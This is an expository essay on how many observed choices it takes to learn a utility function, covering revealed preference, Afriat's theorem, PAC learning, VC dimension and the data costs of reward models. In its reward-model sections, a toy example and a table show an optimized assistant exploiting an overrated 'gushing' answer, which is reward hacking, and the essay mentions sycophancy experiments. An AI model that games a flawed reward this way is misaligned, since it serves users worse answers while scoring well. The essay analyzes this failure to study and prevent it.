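# How many observed choices it takes to learn a person's utility function

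## Choices, utility and the question of how much data is enough

Learning a person's utility function from choices means inferring a numerical account of what they want from what they pick. Economists have worked on this problem since the late 1930s, mostly with records of prices and purchases. In the 2000s computer scientists began to study how many recorded choices it takes before the inferred function can predict new ones, a question economists had largely left alone. The answer depends heavily on which kinds of utility function one considers. A few hundred choices are enough for some kinds, while no number is enough for others.

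### A shopper with two goods

Suppose a shopper buys only coffee and tea, both by the ounce. Each of her options is a bundle, which is a list of quantities, one for each good. An ounce of coffee is worth 3 to her and an ounce of tea is worth 2, so a bundle of c ounces of coffee and t ounces of tea is worth U(c, t) = 3c + 2t. This formula is her utility function, which gives each option a number, higher for options she prefers.

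A shopper gets 3 units of utility from each ounce of coffee and 2 from each ounce of tea. One week both cost $1 an ounce and she has $6 to spend, so she buys 6 ounces of coffee. The next week she has $6 again, but coffee costs $2 an ounce. A dollar spent on coffee now gets her 1.5 units of utility and a dollar spent on tea still gets her 2, so she buys 6 ounces of tea. Each week gives an outsider one observation, which consists of the prices, her budget and the bundle she bought. The outsider can't observe how much utility she gets from an ounce of either drink.

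Her demand function is the rule that maps any prices and budget to the bundle she buys. She spends her whole budget on coffee when coffee costs less than 1.5 times as much as tea, and on tea when coffee costs more than that. At exactly 1.5 times she is indifferent, so theorists add a rule for breaking ties. Deriving the demand function from the utility function takes only arithmetic, but working out the utility function from the demand function is difficult.

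A person's choices can't reveal the scale of her utility function. Suppose her values were 300 and 200. Every bundle's number would grow by the same factor, so the same affordable bundle would still have the highest number, and she would buy what she buys now. Her choices can reveal the ratio of the two values, 1.5, but not their size. *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences* (Balcan, Daniely and colleagues, 2014) therefore fixes the scale by convention, making the values sum to 1, which would turn hers into 0.6 and 0.4.

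### Revealed preference

In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed inferring preferences from purchases. If a shopper buys bundle x when she could have bought bundle y for the same price or less, economists say x is "revealed preferred" to y. If y would have cost less, the preference is strict, because she could have bought y and had money left for a little more of everything. Samuelson's consistency condition compared bundles two at a time. Crawford and De Rock (2013), in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, trace how Hendrik Houthakker extended it to chains of bundles in 1950 and how Hal Varian, in 1982, introduced the version that most later work uses, the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

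A record of purchases satisfies GARP if it contains no cycle, meaning a chain of bundles in which each is revealed preferred to the next and the last is strictly revealed preferred to the first. A utility maximizer who always wants more must satisfy GARP. Utility could never rise from one bundle to the next along such a chain, so the last bundle could not have more utility than the first, as the strict preference requires.

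Sydney Afriat proved the converse, now called Afriat's theorem, in 1967. Any finite record of purchases that satisfies GARP has a utility function that rationalizes it, meaning that in every observation the bundle bought has at least as much utility as anything else the shopper could have afforded. That function can always be continuous, strictly increasing (more is better) and concave (roughly, further amounts add no more than earlier ones did). The "strictly increasing" condition matters because, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, a constant utility function rationalizes every possible record, since a shopper who is indifferent to everything might buy anything.

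Two observations are enough to show both outcomes. A second shopper, whose utility function nobody knows, makes these purchases:

| | Coffee, per ounce | Tea, per ounce | Bundle bought | Amount spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 4 oz coffee, 1 oz tea | $6 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 1 oz coffee, 4 oz tea | $6 |

Each day she spent $6, and the other day's bundle would have cost $9. She could not have afforded it, so neither bundle is revealed preferred to the other and GARP holds. If the bundles were swapped, so that she bought mostly the expensive good each day, she would spend $9 each day when the other day's bundle would have cost $6. Each bundle would then be strictly revealed preferred to the other, and no strictly increasing utility function could explain her choices.

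Afriat's theorem provides a way to construct a utility function that fits the unswapped record, which Fostel, Scarf and Todd (2003) set out explicitly in *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem*. Each observation gives a linear formula whose slopes are that day's prices multiplied by a positive number, and the utility of a bundle is the smallest value that any of the formulas gives it. One result for this shopper is U(c, t) = min(c + 2t, 2c + t). On Monday, everything within her $6 budget satisfies c + 2t ≤ 6, so nothing she could afford has utility above 6, and the bundle she bought has exactly 6. The same check works for Tuesday. The construction is also feasible for a large record, since Fostel and colleagues give a method whose running time grows with the cube of the number of observations.

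### Why a perfect fit may forecast nothing

The formula above is one of many that fit. Adding 2 to its first part gives U(c, t) = min(c + 2t + 2, 2c + t), which also rationalizes both days but assigns Monday's bundle a utility of 8 and Tuesday's a utility of 6. Adding the 2 to the second part instead reverses the ranking. Fostel and colleagues caution against reading much into a utility function built this way. When each chosen bundle was too expensive in every other observation, the recipe can produce any ranking of the chosen bundles.

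The three formulas also forecast different purchases. On Wednesday both goods cost $1 and the shopper has $5. The original formula predicts that she will buy 2.5 ounces of each. The second predicts 3.5 ounces of coffee and 1.5 of tea, and the third predicts 1.5 ounces of coffee and 3.5 of tea. GARP alone narrows the forecast only a little, since any way of spending the $5 that includes between 1 and 4 ounces of coffee is consistent with her choices on Monday and Tuesday. Crawford and De Rock show the same thing with a diagram of two observations and a new budget. They add that the set of possible purchases can only stay the same or shrink as observations accumulate, and that a completely dense record of prices and quantities would determine the preferences. That result doesn't tell us how much we can learn from a finite record, such as 500 receipts.

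More data does not solve the problem on its own, because the fitted function can grow along with the data. Afriat's recipe adds a piece for every observation. Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2018), in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, observe that such a function takes as long to write down as the record it came from, and so tends to overfit, matching the accidents of the record as well as its pattern. Schapire and Cofer (2018), in *COS 511*, describe a classroom exercise in which students in a Princeton course on machine learning theory guessed hidden yes-or-no labels that had been set by coin flips. The best guesser got only 20% wrong on the ten labels set aside for training, then 40% wrong on ten others. With enough guesses, one will fit the past well by luck, and a flexible enough family of utility functions carries the same risk because it contains so many candidates.

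### Probably approximately correct

A forecaster needs a guarantee about new cases. The standard form of this guarantee goes back to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who asked in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984) when a machine that sees random examples of a concept can, with high probability, produce a rule that is nearly right. His question led to the framework called PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct".

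*Introduction to the PAC Model* (Wortman Vaughan, 2011) explains both qualifiers in "probably approximately correct". "Approximately" allows the learner to err on up to a fraction ε of new cases, because a finite sample will generally not determine the rule exactly. "Probably" allows it to miss even that target with probability up to δ, because the sample might be unrepresentative. A learner succeeds on a class of utility functions if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its forecasts are wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases. This must hold for every utility function in the class and for every distribution from which the prices and budgets might come. The sample complexity is the smallest number of observations N that guarantees this.

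The definition assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and that new cases come from the same distribution. Somebody who learns a shopper's habits during a year of cheap coffee therefore has no PAC guarantee for the year after a coffee tax.

### One unknown threshold

The first shopper, who values coffee at 3 and tea at 2, is one of the simplest cases. Let r be the price of coffee divided by the price of tea. She buys coffee when r is at most 1.5 and tea when it is higher. Suppose an observer knows that she has a switching point, r\*, but not where it is. Each week r takes a new random value, and the observer sees what she buys.

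A cautious estimate of r\* is the highest price ratio at which she has bought coffee so far. Call it L. The observer forecasts coffee at ratios up to L and tea above it. Since L can never exceed r\*, a forecast of coffee is always right. All the mistakes fall between L and r\*, where the forecast is tea and she buys coffee. Valiant called this one-sided error, and it makes the count short:

1. Just below r\*, mark off a stretch of price ratios, from some point a up to r\*, that has probability exactly ε. (If all the ratios below r\* together have a probability smaller than ε, the forecasts cannot be wrong more often than that, and there is nothing to prove.)
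2. If even one of the N observed ratios falls in this stretch, then L is at least a, and the forecasts err with probability at most ε.
3. One week's ratio misses the stretch with probability 1 − ε. All N of them miss it with probability (1 − ε)^N, which is never more than e^(−εN).
4. This chance of failure is at most δ as soon as N ≥ (1/ε) ln(1/δ).

To be wrong on at most 5% of new weeks, with 95% confidence, the observer needs 20 × ln 20, or 60 observations. (Using (1 − ε)^N directly, without the rounding in the third step, brings it down to 59.) Other targets give these numbers:

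| Error rate ε | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 30 | 47 | 70 |
| 0.05 | 60 | 93 | 139 |
| 0.01 | 300 | 461 | 691 |

Greater confidence takes fewer extra observations than greater accuracy. Cutting the chance of failure from 1 in 20 to 1 in 1,000 multiplies the number of observations by about 2.3, while cutting the error rate to a fifth multiplies it by five. A less cautious observer might put the estimate midway between the highest ratio at which she bought coffee and the lowest at which she bought tea. That estimate can be too high or too low, so the proof adds the two chances of failure. Wortman Vaughan, and Schapire and Cofer, both arrive at (1/ε) ln(2/δ) observations for an error rate ε and a chance of failure δ, which is 74 when both are 5%.

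Neither formula contains r\* or the distribution of prices, so the observer can calculate N before seeing any receipts. However, the guarantee covers only forecasts, not the value of r\*. If price ratios between 1.2 and 1.5 never occur, L may stay at 1.2 forever without causing a wrong forecast.

Describing a real shopper takes more than one unknown number, and the number of observations needed rises with the variety of utility functions that the observer has to consider. A theorem in Schapire and Cofer's notes covers any finite list of M candidate rules. If one of them fits every observation, and N ≥ (1/ε)(ln M + ln(1/δ)), then with probability at least 1 − δ that rule errs on at most a fraction ε of new cases. With ε and δ both set to 5%, a thousand candidates need 199 observations and a million need 337. Learning is feasible because the requirement grows only with the logarithm of M. The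 theorem does not cover Afriat's class of all increasing concave utility functions, which is infinite. Eyal Beigman and Rakesh Vohra proved in 2006 that no finite number of observations is enough for that class.

### Reward models

The same question arises in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people want, because a common method is to fit a utility function to human choices. Developers show people two outputs of an AI system, typically two answers to the same request, and ask which is better. They then train a reward model, a neural network that scores each output, so that the outputs people chose tend to score higher. This training usually uses the Bradley–Terry model, which converts utility differences into choice probabilities. They then train the AI system itself to produce outputs with high scores. Each comparison is an observation, the outputs are the options, and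 the score corresponds to U. A reward model can fit every comparison in its training data and still misjudge new outputs, just as the three formulas for the second shopper gave the same answers for Monday and Tuesday but different ones for Wednesday. The assumption that new cases resemble old ones is also less safe here than in a shop, because training the system on the scores changes which outputs it produces.

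## Deciding what counts as success: predicting choices, recovering the utility, or acting well

A PAC guarantee limits how often a learner is wrong about new cases, but someone has to define "wrong". A shop needs to predict correctly what its customers will buy next week. An economist who asks how much people value coffee relative to tea needs the numbers in the utility function. A developer who trains an AI system on a reward model needs the system to do what people really prefer. Data that is enough for the shop can be useless to the economist, and a utility function that predicts 99% of choices correctly can still lead the developer's system to pick the worst available option.

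### Predicting choices

Zadimoghaddam and Roth use the learned utility function to forecast which bundle the shopper will buy given new prices and a new budget. They count the forecast as correct if that bundle has exactly as much true utility as the one she buys, even if the two bundles differ. For example, at the switching point of the shopper who values coffee at 3 and tea at 2, a forecast of all tea is correct even if she buys coffee. They use one number, δ, for both the error rate and the failure probability. Balcan and colleagues use the same test but set the two separately, with ε for the error rate and δ for the failure probability.

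Requiring a forecast to match the shopper's choice exactly can make a small error in the estimated utility look serious near her switching point. Suppose coffee costs $1.45 an ounce, tea costs $1, and she has $6. Spending it all on coffee gives her 12.4 units of utility, and spending it all on tea gives her 12. A learner that estimates her switching point as 1.4 will wrongly forecast that she buys only tea, yet buying her the tea would reduce her utility by only 3%. Zadimoghaddam and Roth's looser definition accepts any bundle whose true utility is within a fixed tolerance of the best she could afford, with utility scaled from 0 to 1 to give the tolerance a definite meaning. They point out that such a bundle may look nothing like the one she would choose. The looser test therefore suits a service that shops for her, but it is unsuitable for a shop deciding how much coffee to stock, which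 needs to predict what she will actually buy.

Forecasts of pairwise comparisons are simpler to judge, because each is either right or wrong. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) studies options with d features, each scored between 0 and 1. An option's utility is a weighted sum of its features, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. The paper defines prediction error as the probability that the learned and true utilities rank a random pair differently. The learning is passive, meaning that the pairs come from a distribution the learner does not control.

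Take two answers from an AI assistant, scored for accuracy and warmth. One has scores (0.9, 0.2) and the other (0.4, 0.6), so the difference between them is (0.5, −0.4). A person with weights (0.7, 0.3) prefers the more accurate answer, since 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.4 is positive. A person with weights (0.3, 0.7) prefers the warmer one. In general, the weights define a boundary through the origin (a line for two features, a plane for three), and the person's choice depends only on which side of it the difference falls. Learning theorists call each side a halfspace. Predicting noise-free comparisons is the same problem as learning a halfspace, which they have studied for decades, and the number of observations it needs is

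N = O((d + log(1/δ))/ε),

where the O means "at most a constant times".

Ge and colleagues credit this count to a 1989 paper by Blumer and colleagues, but the bound in that paper has an extra factor of log(1/ε). Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues removed the factor in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (2020) for the support vector machine, a standard method that chooses the boundary that fits the data with the widest margin. Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1974, and Ehrenfeucht and colleagues in 1989, had already shown that no method can do better by more than a constant factor. Steve Hanneke had reached the same count in 2016 with a method that takes a majority vote among many candidate boundaries. The support vector machine suits preferences better because it returns one set of weights, and therefore one utility function, whereas a majority vote among utility functions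 can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no single utility function can.

With 10 features and both ε and δ at 5%, the formula gives 260 comparisons, before multiplying by the unknown constant. With 100 features it gives about 2,060. Learning to predict choices therefore takes few comparisons, at least when people answer without noise.

### Recovering the weights

The economist wants the weights themselves, and so does anyone who plans to use them where the options differ from those in the data. Ge and colleagues measure the error as the squared distance between the learned weights and the true ones. They prove that a passive learner can't always make this error small, even if people never make mistakes and the learner sees any number of comparisons.

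Their proof uses an uninformative set of pairs, in which the second answer is always both more accurate and warmer than the first. One pair might be (0.3, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.9), with a difference of (0.2, 0.5). Choosing the second answer gains 0.2 for a person who cares only about accuracy, with weights (1, 0), and 0.5 for a person who cares only about warmth, with weights (0, 1). Everybody else's gain lies between those two numbers, so everybody chooses the second answer. The same happens in every other pair, so the learner would see identical records from these two people, even after ten million comparisons.

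It must therefore give the same estimate for both. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are √2 apart, so any estimate is at least √2/2 from one of them, a squared error of at least 1/2. Even a random guess has a squared error of 1/2 or more at least half the time for at least one of the two people.

Ge and colleagues state the impossibility theorem for every tolerance and failure probability between 0 and 1, which is more than the argument supports. With two features, a learner that always answers (0.5, 0.5) never has a squared error above 1/2. The theorem does hold when the tolerance and failure probability are both below 1/2. The correction makes no practical difference, because nobody who wants to know the weights would accept higher values.

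On the same pairs, a learner can predict perfectly without any observations, because all permitted weights imply that the person will choose the second answer, and she always does. But no number of observations of these choices will let it recover the weights.

Real data usually include some pairs in which people have to give up some of one feature to get more of another. With two features the weights are (v, 1 − v), so only v is unknown. If one answer is more accurate by a and less warm by b, a person chooses it when va > (1 − v)b, or v > b/(a + b). Each choice therefore shows whether v is above or below a cut at b/(a + b), just as each week's purchase showed whether the coffee drinker's switching point was above or below that week's price ratio. For the pair with difference (0.5, −0.4), the cut is at 0.44.

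What the learner finds out about v depends on where the cuts fall. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probability of a wrong forecast equals the gap between the learned v and the true one. Prediction and recovery then need the same data, so the 74 observations that bring the error rate under 5% with 95% confidence also locate v to within 0.05. If every cut lies below 0.3 or above 0.7, the learner can forecast every comparison but still not be able to tell a v of 0.35 from a v of 0.65. Ge and colleagues describe the same thing for more features. Each comparison rules out some of the weights that still fit, and recovery requires comparisons that leave only weights close to the true ones.

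The variety of the pairs matters more than their number for recovering the utility. As later sections explain, a learner that can choose its own pairs can recover the weights quickly, and random errors in the person's choices can also reveal the weights if the learner knows what form the errors take.

### Acting on what was learned

The developer's criterion is regret, the true utility lost by acting on the learned utility instead of the true one. For a system that answers requests, *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) defines regret as the true utility of the best answer minus that of the answer with the highest learned utility, averaged over requests.

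Good estimates of the weights keep regret low whatever the options are. The system picks the option with the highest learned utility, so it picks a worse option than the best one only because of errors in the weights. Regret can't exceed the square root of the number of features, √d, times the distance between the learned weights and the true ones. With 10 features and a distance of 0.01, regret is at most about 0.03.

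Good predictions don't give this protection. Prediction error is an average over the pairs in the data, but a system that maximizes the learned utility searches for the option that scores highest, and that option may score highest because the learner overrates it. A mistake about options that make up 0.5% of the data barely affects the average, but it can determine everything the optimized system does.

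A learned utility can predict choices well and still lead an assistant to act badly. In a small example, a user cares only about accuracy, so the true weights on accuracy and warmth are (1, 0). The assistant's ordinary answers have no warmth, and their accuracies are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One answer in 200 is gushing and empty, with accuracy 0 and warmth 1. The learned weights are (0.5, 0.5).

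These weights rank any two ordinary answers correctly. They fail only when a pair contains one ordinary and one gushing answer, which has probability 2 × 0.005 × 0.995, or about 1%. A learner could arrive at these weights because they fit every observation until such a pair turns up, and there is a 5% chance that 300 comparisons will include none. That matches the PAC guarantee for an error rate of 1% with 95% confidence. However, the gushing answer scores 0.5, and every ordinary answer scores half its accuracy, which is less. A system that always picks the highest-scoring answer will therefore give only gushing answers. Its regret is 1, the largest possible, while picking answers at random would give an average true utility of about 0.5.

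Milder optimization, such as best-of-N sampling, does less harm. In best-of-N sampling, the system drafts N answers and returns the one with the highest score (N here is the number of drafts, not of observations). The table doubles the scores so that an ordinary answer's score equals its true utility. Doubling doesn't change how the answers rank. Regret is the utility lost by choosing the draft with the highest score instead of the one with the highest true utility.

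| Drafts per request | Average score of the chosen answer | Its average true utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Picking the highest-scoring of ten drafts improves the assistant, but picking from a thousand makes it much worse, even though the score keeps rising. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that this pattern is general. Their upper bound on the regret of best-of-N sampling has two terms. One falls as the number of drafts grows, because good answers are more likely to appear among them. The other rises with the square root of the number of drafts, because overrated answers become more likely too. They also construct cases in which regret does grow at this rate.

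More comparisons would help, but the learner would need roughly 100 times as many. To keep the chance of a gushing reply below 5% with a thousand drafts, it could misjudge at most about 1 in 20,000 answers, which corresponds to a prediction error ε of 0.01% instead of 1%. The number of comparisons needed for prediction is proportional to 1/ε, so with 10 features the learner would need about 130,000 instead of 1,300, again leaving out the constant factor.

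### Coverage

The example goes wrong because the optimized system produces something that the training data hardly contain. Theorists measure this with a coverage coefficient, C. For each answer, divide the probability that the optimized system gives it by its probability in the training data. Square these ratios and average them over the training data. C is 1 if the system behaves just like its data and grows as the two diverge. (Some papers call the square root of this number the coefficient.)

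Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove that the gap between the system's average score and its average true utility is at most

√(C × mean squared error of the scores on the training data).

In the example, a system that always gushes gives that answer 200 times as often as it appears in the data, so C is 200. The scores are off by 1 on 0.5% of answers, so the mean squared error is 0.005. The bound is therefore √(200 × 0.005) = 1. The actual gap is also 1, because the system scores 1 but has a true utility of 0, so the inequality can't be tightened without further assumptions.

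The bound has two practical weaknesses. If the system produces anything that never appears in the data, C is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Developers also usually can't calculate the mean squared error because, as Tang and colleagues note, comparisons don't reveal the true utilities that the scores should match.

Developers commonly restrain the system by penalizing its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original system, which measures how far its distribution of answers has moved. The resulting system multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(score/c), where c is the strength of the penalty. In the example, the best strength is about 0.07, which yields an average true utility of 0.87. If c is only 0.001, 83% of the answers are gushing and the average drops to 0.17. The penalty helps, but finding the best strength requires the true utility,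 which the developer doesn't know.

Researchers have changed their minds about how much this penalty achieves. Zhu and colleagues studied linear utilities fitted to noisy comparisons by maximum likelihood, the usual method, which picks the weights that make the observed choices most probable. They found that for any number of comparisons, there are cases in which the average regret from choosing the option with the highest fitted utility is at least 0.1. A pessimistic version lowers the scores of options the data say little about. Its regret shrinks in proportion to √((d + log(1/δ))/N), provided the data cover the good options. They suggested that the regularization already used for language models could supply this pessimism.

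*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) shows that the KL penalty is too weak to limit the effect of errors in the scores. If utilities range from 0 to 1, a KL penalty of strength c can let the system multiply the probability of a rare answer by as much as about e^(1/c). A penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the square of the probability ratios, limits the factor to about 1 + 1/c. At a strength of 0.1, the limits are about 22,000 for KL and 11 for chi-squared. The chi-squared divergence also equals the coverage coefficient up to a constant, so the new penalty directly penalizes the quantity that amplifies errors in the scores.

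With this penalty, the number of comparisons needed to bring regret below a target η grows as

C\* log(M/δ)/η²,

where M is the number of candidate systems and C\* is the coverage coefficient of whatever good system one wants to match. Without enough pessimism, the count depends instead on the worst-covered candidate, however bad that candidate is. Halving the target for regret quadruples the data, while halving the error rate in the formula for prediction only doubles it. Part of that difference comes from noise, since this theorem assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model and the formula for prediction assumes that they never err.

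The theorem also requires that the candidates include the system that is optimal under the penalty, and that the data come from the original system. The formula leaves out a factor that grows exponentially with the range of utilities. The right strength for the penalty depends on C\*, which the developer doesn't know, and using a default strength that ignores C\* replaces it with its square in the formula. The gain can also be small. In the example, the best chi-squared penalty raises the average true utility only from 0.87 to 0.89.

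No penalty can make up for good answers that are missing from the data. Huang and colleagues (2025) show that for any method, there are cases in which regret is at least a quarter of √(C\* × mean squared error). If C\* is 200 and the mean squared error is 0.005, as in the example, regret in those cases is at least 0.25. They also give a method based on the chi-squared penalty whose regret matches this limit up to a constant. Unlike best-of-N sampling, it keeps its guarantee as the number of drafts grows. Better algorithms can thus remove the damage from over-trusting the scores, but reducing regret further requires more accurate scores or data with better coverage.

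A developer can improve coverage by choosing which outputs people judge. A common but expensive way is to work in rounds, collecting new comparisons on the current system's outputs and retraining the reward model each time. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) proposes envelope sampling, which means collecting a single batch of expert labels on outputs that the system would favor after optimization, with extra weight on the rarer ones. The paper analyzes a model much like the example, with many kinds of bad output, all rare and all overrated, where each label corrects only the score of the output it belongs to.

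Suppose there are 100 such kinds, which together make up 0.5% of outputs. Their theorem implies that after about 14,000 labels on randomly drawn outputs, there is still a 95% probability that enough errors remain for a strongly optimized system to produce almost only bad outputs. With envelope sampling, about 1,540 labels are enough to correct every error with the same probability. A real reward model would generalize from each label to similar outputs, so both counts are likely too pessimistic. Envelope sampling also worked in experiments on drafting clinical notes and on a controlled test of sycophancy, where labels on the original system's outputs did not stop the system from exploiting flaws in the scores. The theory assumes that the true utility stays close to the original scores, which a developer typically cannot verify, as Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge.

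## Choosing a class of utility functions, and why "any reasonable utility" cannot be learned

Whichever of these goals a learner has, it needs a class of utility functions, the set of candidates in which it looks for the person's own. Sixty observations were enough for the shopper who buys only coffee or only tea because the observer already knew that she had a single switching point. A cautious analyst might prefer to assume less, for example only that utility is increasing and concave, but Beigman and Vohra proved that no finite number of observations is enough for that class.

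### Shattering and the VC dimension

The switching-point class already contains infinitely many candidates, so their number can't explain the difference. What matters is how many patterns of choice a class can produce. Suppose an observer sees what the shopper buys when coffee costs 1.2 times as much as tea, and again when it costs 1.8 times as much. There are four conceivable patterns:

| At a ratio of 1.2 | At a ratio of 1.8 | Switching point that produces it |
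|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Coffee | 1.8 or higher |
| Coffee | Tea | From 1.2 up to 1.8 |
| Tea | Tea | Below 1.2 |
| Tea | Coffee | None |

A class shatters a set of questions if every possible pattern of answers comes from some member of the class. The switching-point class shatters any single price ratio, since some shoppers would buy coffee at that ratio and others tea, but it never shatters two. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class is the size of the largest set it shatters, so the switching-point class has VC dimension 1.

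*On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories* (Basu and Echenique, 2020) explains the idea with a theorist, Alice, and a skeptical journal editor, Bob. Alice can't tamper with her subjects' answers, but she writes the questionnaire. If her theory shatters the questionnaire, meaning it can fit every possible set of answers, Bob learns nothing from the theory's fit to the answers she collects. To rule this out by length alone, the questionnaire must have more questions than the theory's VC dimension.

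The VC dimension V of a class also determines how much data learning takes. Blumer and colleagues proved in 1989 that a class is PAC learnable if and only if V is finite. The sample complexity is then (V + ln(1/δ))/ε, up to a constant factor. This is the formula for comparisons of options with d features, with d replaced by V.

Weak assumptions about preferences can leave a class of utility functions with infinite VC dimension. Suppose an analyst assumes only that a viewer can rank all films, and draws questions at random from a list of 10,000 pairs in which no film appears twice. Every pattern of answers fits some ranking, so the class shatters the list. After 500 answers, at least 95% of the pairs are still unseen, and the analyst has learned nothing about them. If the viewer's preference within each pair had been set by a coin flip, any forecast for an unseen pair would be wrong half the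 time, and the overall error rate would average at least 47.5%. Collecting more answers doesn't solve the problem, because for any number of answers N, the same argument applies to a list of 20N pairs.

### Increasing, concave utilities

Because a shopper's purchases are quantities rather than yes-or-no outcomes, the equivalent measure is the fat-shattering dimension. Suppose each budget has a threshold, say 50 ounces of coffee, and the margin is 30 ounces. The class shatters a set of budgets at that margin if, for every way of labeling the budgets "high" or "low", some utility function in the class implies buying at least 80 ounces at every "high" budget and at most 20 at every "low" one. The margin keeps small differences in demand from counting.

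Beigman and Vohra prove their impossibility result by showing that the class of increasing utility functions has infinite fat-shattering dimension. Zadimoghaddam and Roth report that the result applies to every algorithm, however slow, if the learning guarantee must hold for every distribution of prices and budgets. Requiring concavity as well doesn't help, because by Afriat's theorem any finite record of choices that fits some increasing utility function also fits one that is also concave.

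A shopper who faces constant prices shows how this happens. Coffee and tea both cost $1 an ounce, and her monthly budget varies between $100 and $200. In some months she buys 20 ounces of coffee and spends the rest on tea, and in others she buys 20 ounces of tea and spends the rest on coffee. Take any N different budgets and any pattern of coffee months and tea months:

1. The bundle she buys with a larger budget costs more than the whole of any smaller budget. Revealed preference therefore runs only from larger budgets to smaller ones.
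2. A chain that runs in one direction can't form a cycle, so the record satisfies GARP, and Afriat's theorem supplies an increasing, concave utility function that fits it.
3. That function may depend only on total ounces, which would leave her indifferent between all the ways of spending her budget. Bending each of its pieces slightly downward, away from the bundle she bought, makes that bundle the only best choice. If the bend is small enough, the function is still increasing and concave.

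She buys either 20 ounces of coffee or at least 80, so the class shatters the N budgets with a margin of 30 ounces, whatever N is. The argument about films applies here too. There are about 10,000 whole-cent budgets between $100 and $200, and we can learn nothing from 500 receipts about what she would buy with the others.

The damage from wrong forecasts depends on the learner's goal. The two kinds of bundle here can have almost the same utility, so wrong forecasts would hurt a shop that stocks coffee but hardly matter to a service that shops for her. The damage also depends on the distribution. If her budget took only ten values, a learner could remember what she bought with each.

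### Smooth demand

Beigman and Vohra made demand learnable again by limiting how abruptly it can change. Suppose one more dollar can change the shopper's coffee purchase by at most 2 ounces. Her budget must then change by at least $30 for her purchase to go from 20 ounces to 80, so at most four budgets between $100 and $200 can be shattered at the same margin.

Later papers describe the condition differently. Zadimoghaddam and Roth call it a bounded-jump condition, while *Learning from Rational Behavior* (2015) limits how fast the utility function can change. A limit on utility alone would not be enough to forecast purchases, because the constant-price shopper's purchases still change sharply even though her utility is nearly a smooth function of total ounces.

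Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, put the limit on demand. They assume that the bundle never changes by more than L times the change in prices and income, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz condition. With d goods, they show that a sufficient number of observations is

N = O((1/ε²) × (ln²(1/ε) × (L/ε)^(d+1) + ln(1/δ))),

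where ε is now the average distance between the forecast bundle and the real one.

This guarantee requires many observations because the number of goods is in the exponent. With L = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, two goods require about 530,000 observations and ten goods require about 53 trillion, before multiplying by the unknown constant. (The exponent falls by one if choices stay the same when all prices and income rise in proportion, as they do for any utility maximizer.) The numbers are this large partly because the proof covers smooth functions in general and doesn't use the fact that these functions describe a shopper's demand.

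Demand also does not have to be smooth to be learnable. The shopper who values coffee at 3 and tea at 2 switches abruptly from all coffee to all tea, which violates the Lipschitz condition, but her demand was easy to learn. An analyst with a few hundred receipts gains much more from assuming a simple formula than from assuming smoothness, as long as the formula is roughly right.

### Choices under uncertainty

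Basu and Echenique calculate the VC dimension of three well-known theories of choice between bets whose odds nobody knows. A bet pays an amount that depends on which of S possible states of the world occurs, such as the color of a ball drawn from an urn. All three theories here take payoffs at face value, so the only unknown is what the person believes:

- **Expected utility:** she assigns one probability to each state and chooses the bet with the higher average payoff.
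- **Choquet expected utility:** she assigns a weight to every set of states, and the weight of "black or yellow" need not be the sum of the weights of "black" and "yellow". A bet's value is the sum of its steps in payoff, each multiplied by the weight of the states that pay at least that much.
- **Max-min expected utility:** she considers several assignments of probabilities possible, and judges each bet by the assignment that makes it look worst.

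The two more flexible theories can explain a pattern named after Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but also prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". No single probability for black is consistent with both choices, but someone who assumes the least favorable proportion for each bet would make both.

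That flexibility requires more data. Basu and Echenique put the VC dimension of expected utility at S, though the exact value is S − 1 because the probabilities must sum to 1. With two states, only one probability is unknown, so the dimension is 1, as it is for the shopper's switching point. For Choquet expected utility, they prove a lower bound equal to the number of ways to pick half of the states and an upper bound of 2^S + 1. The table shows how many comparisons these dimensions imply when ε and δ are both 5%, again without the constant factor.

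| States | Expected utility: dimension | Comparisons | Choquet: dimension | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 120 | 6 to 17 | 180 to 400 |
| 10 | 9 | 240 | 252 to 1,025 | 5,100 to 21,000 |
| 20 | 19 | 440 | 184,756 to 1,048,577 | 3.7 to 21 million |

For max-min expected utility with three or more states, the dimension is infinite. With three states, each assignment of probabilities is a point in a triangle, and the person's set of assignments is a convex region inside it. N straight lines can cut N separate slivers off the edge of a circle drawn in the triangle. Each line corresponds to asking whether she would take a particular bet or a fixed sum. She takes the fixed sum if her region reaches into that sliver, because some probabilities she considers possible then make the bet worth less than the sum. A region can reach into any selection of slivers and stay out of the rest,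 so every pattern of N answers is possible, for any N. With two states, the region is an interval, which has only two ends, and the dimension is 2.

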